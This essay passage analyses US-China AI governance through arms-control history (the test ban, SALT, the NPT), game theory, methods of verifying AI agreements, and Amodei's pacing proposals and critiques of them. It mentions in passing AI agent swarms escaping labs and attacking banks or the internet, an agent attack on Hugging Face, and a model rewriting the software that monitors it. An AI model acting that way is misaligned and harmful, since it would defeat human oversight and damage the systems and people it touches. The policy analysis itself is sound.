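A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, but the vaccine may still work. The profits are a good reason to check the trial results, and the claim should be judged by those results. Amodei's warnings should likewise be judged by the evidence for them. If advanced AI is dangerous, the people who build it will be among the first to know, and many of them will own shares in their companies.

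Carr's own judgement suffered when he let suspicion replace evidence. In the first edition of his book he praised the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler, as an example of peaceful change. He dropped the passage from the 1946 edition. He had seen how the language of peace served British interests, but not how much worse a German order would be. Someone who dismisses every warning about Chinese power as American self-interest could make a similar mistake.

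Moral language can also restrain the people who use it. The political theorist Jon Elster, writing in the 1990s about how assemblies draft constitutions, described the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate who wants a rule because it helps him has to defend it in public by appealing to the common good. If the principle he cites matches his interests too neatly, nobody will believe him, so he has to choose one that goes partly against them. He also can't easily drop the principle when it becomes inconvenient. He may end up with a fairer rule than he wanted, even if his motives never improve.

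Frank Schimmelfennig found something similar between states. In *The Community Trap* (2001), he asked why the European Union agreed to admit poor countries from central and eastern Europe, even though some members expected to lose subsidies and influence and the applicants had little bargaining power. Western governments had said throughout the Cold War that their community was open to every European democracy. When the applicants held them to it, reluctant members could not refuse without seeming to betray their own principles. This is known as rhetorical entrapment. Ten countries joined in 2004, eight of them formerly communist. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova have since argued that the existing members also expected to gain from enlargement, so shame was probably not the whole cause.

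Entrapment works only if the speaker values the audience's opinion. American and Chinese officials can ignore each other's accusations of hypocrisy more easily than EU governments can, because EU governments meet constantly and think of themselves as a community. But the audience can also be a government's own citizens. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included a passage on human rights, mainly to get recognition of Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to monitor their own governments' compliance. The authorities jailed many of them, but could no longer call human rights a purely foreign demand.

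AI governance could offer similar opportunities. African governments can cite China's talk of equal development if a Chinese company refuses them technical data. American voters can ask why a country that claims to lead for the sake of freedom lets its police buy citizens' data. These arguments would be much weaker if leaders spoke only about winning, so people with little power have reason to want leaders to keep using moral language, and to hold them to it.

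### How to tell a principle from an excuse

One useful test is whether a moral principle also binds whoever invokes it. Amodei's coalition does fairly well in theory, since the United States would have to change its surveillance law to qualify. Anthropic's own limits on military use are narrower than they may sound. It refuses to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but this limit, as Fudan University describes it, does not mention foreigners. China's opposition to cutting off supplies does worse on this test, because China restricts exports of minerals that other countries' industries need.

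A speaker's willingness to accept losses is better evidence of commitment. In early 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The defence secretary also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Fudan University treats the refusal, too, as part of the company's brand. But if accepting the Pentagon's terms would have been taken as greed, nothing Anthropic did could have counted in its favour. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic cares about those two limits, but weaker evidence of its commitment to the pause, which it would join only if its competitors did.

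By the same test, the US government doesn't seem to believe its strongest statements about China. In 2025 it planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips there in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. A government that thought Chinese leadership in AI was the greatest threat to American freedom would be unlikely to help China gain that lead in exchange for a share of chip sales.

Another test is whether the speaker would accept the same rule if their own country were behind. American officials who defend chip controls could imagine a Chinese-led coalition denying the United States the best chips until it met the coalition's standards. Chinese officials who oppose such controls could consider how China acts in industries it already leads. In December 2023 it banned exports of technology for processing rare earths, much as the United States limits exports of chipmaking equipment. India shows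 how views can change with position. In 2008 the group of countries that controls nuclear exports exempted India from its usual rules, and in 2016 India applied to join the group.

A supporter of democratic leadership can reasonably answer that the two sides aren't interchangeable, because courts and voters can stop a democratic government. But that moral argument would no longer apply to a leader who weakened those protections to win.

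Finally, somebody other than the speaker has to judge whether the promise was kept. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check the countries without nuclear weapons, but nobody with authority over the nuclear powers checks their progress towards disarmament. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to sue Britain over disarmament in 2014, but the International Court of Justice declined to hear the case. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies has a related weakness. Karpf asks who would pay them, and expects evaluators earning a fraction of their neighbours' salaries to soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which depended on Enron's fees and approved its misleading accounts.

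A leader can accept outside oversight without giving up its lead. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan feared that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their nuclear industries but spare American ones. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same international inspectors, though the treaty would not require it. The United States kept its weapons, and the offer excluded facilities tied to national security. But it gave American allies some reason to believe that the rules were not just a way to hold back their industries.

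## How rivals can agree without shared values

Two governments that regard each other's moral claims as excuses may still fear the same disaster, and they can bargain to prevent it. Such an arrangement is a modus vivendi, which the parties keep only while the balance of power and interests makes it worthwhile. Both must prefer the bargain to unrestrained competition, and each must be able to tell whether the other is complying and to respond to a breach.

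### Cooperation between enemies

The American political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how far self-interest can lead such rivals to cooperate in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move, so it never defected first, retaliated immediately, and resumed cooperating as soon as its opponent did. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, which Tit for Tat also won.

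He found similar behaviour in the trenches of the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill, because the other side would reply in kind. Their generals eventually broke up these truces by ordering raids, which soldiers could not fake.

Reciprocity works only if the states expect to meet again. In the low-risk race described earlier, each state gets 4 points if both hold back, 8 if it races alone and −2 if both race. Suppose they play repeatedly, and once a state cheats, its rival races in every later round. The cheating state gets 8 once and −2 in each round after that. If w is the probability after each round that there will be another, holding back gives a higher expected total when 4/(1 − w) > 8 − 2w/(1 − w), which means w must be above 0.4.

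This assumes that the rival notices at once. If a state can race secretly for three rounds, w³ must be above 0.4, so w must be above about 0.74. Quicker detection can therefore sustain a bargain even when neither side has become more trustworthy. But w would fall as either country approached superintelligence, since winning might end the game.

Mistakes can also wreck a bargain. If one Tit for Tat player misreads a cooperative move as a betrayal, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they may keep punishing each other indefinitely. A swarm of AI agents that escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank would look much like a deliberate attack. Beijing would need a quick way to find out whether it was an accident, and some reason to believe the answer.

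### Rawls's objection

Rawls thought a modus vivendi was a poor foundation for a society even when it worked. He modeled the idea on a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty because the terms ensure it would be worse off breaking it, but remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. He compared this to religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only where neither could win.

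The history of missile defence supports him. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build very few defences against each other's missiles, because defences on one side would have led the other to build more missiles. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was much weaker. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal that December, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but could do little about it.

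The balance could shift much faster in AI, where a few months separate the two countries. An AI agreement might still be worth having even if it lasted only two years, compared with the missile treaty's thirty. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on making AI do what people intend.

### The test ban of 1963

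The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating an end to all nuclear tests in 1958. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but seismologists of the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected that the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering two or three.

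The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a partial ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It "banned only what could be seen", in the words of The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, so it needed no inspectors. Each side could also respond to a breach. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere.

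Radioactive fallout declined, but the arms race continued. After the treaty, the United States carried out more nuclear tests than it had before, all of them underground. A ban on the visible part of AI development could have the same weakness if companies moved their work where nobody could see it.

### Counting launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, went further by limiting weapons themselves. A five-year agreement signed in May 1972 capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Negotiators chose launchers because satellites could photograph a silo or a submarine under construction, but not a missile stored in a shed. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A joint commission met in private to discuss anything that looked suspicious.

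A cap on launchers left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile, and both did. SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this partly through counting rules. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, however many it actually carried. The negotiators gave up some accuracy for a number both sides could check. The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

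### What inspectors could count in AI

Some parts of AI, like missile silos, are hard to hide. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts China's share of the world's computing capacity for AI at roughly 15 per cent. The United States has about three-quarters, so the two governments could bring about nine-tenths of it under common rules by opening their facilities to each other.

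Inspectors could also estimate the size of a training run. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 of these chips about a month, or 10,000 of them about nine and a half months. To hide the run, a developer would need a very large site or a lot of time, or would have to divide the work less efficiently among many small sites.

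A photograph of a data centre can't show what its chips are doing. From outside, a data centre that is training a model looks "exactly like one answering questions about recipes", according to The New Indian Express. Newer training methods make the two harder to tell apart even from inside, because a model now learns partly by producing millions of answers that are then scored, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. Improvements in algorithms are even harder to count. If a treaty capped chips, developers would try to get more out of each one, just as the superpowers got more out of each missile launcher.

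Researchers have designed ways of checking what chips do without revealing the model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later get a record of the training run from the developer and repeat short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to get past all six. But Baker and his co-authors warned that many of these technologies had yet to be built or seriously tested.

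Both countries would have to trust the equipment too. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American legislators had proposed that exported chips report their location. Beijing would be just as suspicious of a monitoring device designed only by Americans, and Washington would worry that Chinese inspectors might learn how the best American models work.

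*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what leading models already use, and monitor all but small groups of chips. The drafters admit that it would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, but they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

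Many employees of AI companies also want better ways to verify a slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes a staff letter from July that asked for tools to confirm that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The signatories wanted countries to coordinate on building the tools. The Korea Times' commentary proposes slowing down first, to allow time to build them. That is difficult if each government refuses to slow down until the tools exist, so the first step has to be one that a government can safely take even if its rival cheats.

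### Amodei's ladder

Amodei's September essay starts with steps of this kind. Its plan for coordination with China has four levels, which *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express lists from least to most ambitious. Each level would need different checks.

| Level | What governments would agree | What they would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI assistance for biological weapons | Whether models refuse dangerous requests, and whether users can remove the safeguards |
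| 2 | Tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release | Whether the tests are adequate, and whether the released model is the one that passed |
| 3 | A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems | How much each laboratory's models contribute to their successors |
| 4 | A full pause | Whether any large group of chips anywhere is training a more capable model |

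A ban on AI help with biological weapons is the easiest agreement to start with. American experts can question a public Chinese model and see what it refuses to answer, and Chinese experts can do the same with American models. The ban would also have to cover how companies release models, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A government could still keep a secret model for its own weapons programme, much as the Soviet Union kept its Biopreparat programme secret. But neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, so both would gain from controlling public models.

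Testing before release requires more openness. Inspectors could compare fingerprints of the tested and released models to see whether a company had switched them. But an agreement that applied only at release would not cover the harm a model can do before then, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents from a company's own test.

Amodei compares the speed limit with SALT and considers it just at the edge of what is possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count what SALT limited, whereas a rate of self-improvement "cannot be counted from anywhere". This is a good objection, though SALT also provides a partial answer. Governments could limit something countable that goes with self-improvement, such as the computing power a laboratory uses for research. They could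 also adopt a counting rule that treats every large data centre as a research site unless its owner lets inspectors verify otherwise. Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published the improvement in its models' perplexity and proposed it as a direct measure of progress for use in pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The measure would be convenient, but it comes from the company being measured, and it can miss abilities that a model acquires in later stages of training.

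A full pause would in one way be easier to check than a speed limit, because inspectors would not have to measure how fast anyone was progressing. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, a single leftover missile would have proved a breach. But a secret training run would be most valuable when everyone else had stopped. In June, Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require that "each can verify that the others have actually stopped", a condition the Council on Foreign Relations treats as extremely complex arms control. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, considers a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

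### Can China be expected to agree?

Amodei wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks would give both countries more room to negotiate limits later. But he also fears that a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months, well before those negotiations. His plan also gives China little reason to sign an agreement. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. A threat might get China to sign, but China would have less reason to comply once the threat weakened.

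The New Indian Express makes a related criticism, using the model by Roussel and colleagues in which the leader pauses and the country behind keeps racing. In that model, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, he has his priorities backwards. Chinese officials might distrust alarming data from an American company, but they would find it harder to dismiss if their own laboratories could reproduce the results.

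Amodei's language may be another obstacle. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Lorenzo Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci would talk about what both countries stand to lose, as the SALT negotiators did. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate. However, the 2018 American survey experiment found that a message about competing with China had little effect. Soviet and American leaders also signed treaties despite saying far worse about each other.

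### What the November essay changes

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, leaves the international part of the plan almost unchanged. Amodei still wants coordination with China on AI safety while the United States maintains its export controls, and he praises the White House in a footnote for setting up a hotline. Most of the essay is about American legislation. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first and that people can build it safely.

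One domestic proposal could make the speed limit easier to check. After developing a significantly more capable model, a laboratory would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Inspectors would check dates and records of who had used the model, which is simpler than measuring a rate of self-improvement. They would still have to work inside the laboratory, and nothing in the essay suggests that China would let them.

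Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, criticises Amodei for apparently expecting domestic measures to make the risk very small. Lifland's team at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks safety researchers need many years, far more than the American lead could provide, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under his proposal, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

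Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control advanced AI. If two years are enough, domestic limits might provide much of that time. If it takes ten, no lead anyone now predicts would be long enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's opening pause is also a gamble. In an assurance game it could give Beijing the confidence to hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma Beijing would use the time to catch up.

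### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November that year. It includes no inspections, and neither country could easily tell if the other had broken it, but both have a strong self-interest in keeping it.

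AI returned to the US-China agenda in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the preparatory exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". When Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the two governments announced an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. At the same summit, they arranged to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Linking AI to trade could help enforce later AI agreements, because a government could respond to a small breach by delaying a tariff cut instead of resuming a race. But a trade dispute, over soybeans for example, could also derail the AI talks.

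The US and Chinese governments did not agree on what to call the subject of their talks. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". Three days after the summit, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still calling the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The two governments can hold talks while using different names for them, just as people can support the same rule for different reasons. The disagreement would matter more in a treaty, which has to define the systems it covers. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people.

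Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Guo called the dialogue "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role. Bessent had a narrower agenda, suggesting that the two sides might work out protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. David Sacks doubts the value of any such agreement because he thinks nobody could verify China's compliance. His objection is strong against a speed limit or a pause but weak against a channel for reporting accidents, since a government that reports an accident loses little if its rival stays silent about its own.

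The US-China channel for AI incidents still lacks the details that would make it useful. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would share. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 but did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

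The governments had promised a further exchange by November. On 10 November the exchange of testing methods was still only a plan, and public accounts don't make clear whether the formal dialogue met then. VOA has also reported that the two leaders agreed on human control of military "SI". If the agreement covers conventional weapons, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement. But its value would depend on the definition of human control, which both governments have so far kept loose.

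### What moral agreement adds to a bargain

Satellite images can show what a government has built without settling whether it has broken a treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The missile defence treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was deep inside the Soviet Union. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft. The argument lasted until October 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

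AI agreements will produce many arguments about what they cover, because almost every system has several uses. If both governments accept that an agreement is meant to keep people in control, they can use that purpose as a standard for judging cases the text does not mention. A laboratory that let a model rewrite the software monitoring it would violate that purpose, even if it used no more chips than the agreement allowed. A government could still argue in bad faith, but it would have to defend its conduct to officials and scientists who shared the standard.

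Moral conviction can also help a government win domestic support for an agreement. Parents in the 1950s learned that fallout was leaving radioactive strontium in their children's teeth, and women marched against nuclear testing. The US Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19. SALT dealt with launcher numbers, which few voters understood, and its supporters had a weaker answer to the claim that Moscow had got the better deal.

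The test ban also outlasted the balance of power that produced it. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since China in 1980, although China and France never joined the treaty. By then, condemnation of fallout had spread far beyond the original parties. Self-interest partly explains this restraint, because countries could learn most of what they needed from underground tests. The missile defence treaty had no comparable public support, and it limited defences that American leaders had come to want.

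Rawls allowed that a modus vivendi could grow into something more secure. People who at first tolerate each other because they have to may come to value the arrangement after living under it, and adjust their other beliefs to fit. American and Chinese scientists who spent years investigating accidents together might come to care about the rules in the same way. This would take time, and until then the early agreements would have to rest on self-interest.

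### Two leaders and everyone else

Bargains between the strongest powers can protect their position against weaker ones. In 1963 China, which was close to having a bomb, condemned the nuclear test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the monopoly of countries that had already tested. It had reason to be suspicious, because President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act, or let the United States act, to stop the Chinese programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

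China is now one of the two countries whose agreement matters most, and Brazil or India could make the same complaint about a bargain on AI. The fairness of that complaint would depend on whom the bargain restricts. If Washington and Beijing limit their own most powerful models, other countries become safer and mainly lose some of the benefits of faster progress. If the two agree to stop others from training large models while they continue, they protect their lead. Even limits on themselves could become unfair if the two decided without other countries which uses of AI were safe, or didn't share warnings about dangerous systems.

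The Korea Times suggests that countries without the computing power for frontier models should pool their resources to gain influence over standards. Ryan wants the UN to start work on verification and would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting rules for testing and reporting. A universal process could easily be too slow to set limits on the two leading countries, but other governments can ask for information before those limits are in place.

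Rival governments have a precedent in the agreement that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the accident for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring a state to notify others quickly of a nuclear accident that might affect them. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it on the day it opened for signature. Washington and Beijing could similarly extend their incident channel to other countries, so that a hospital in Nairobi would learn about an escaped AI system at the same time as the two governments.
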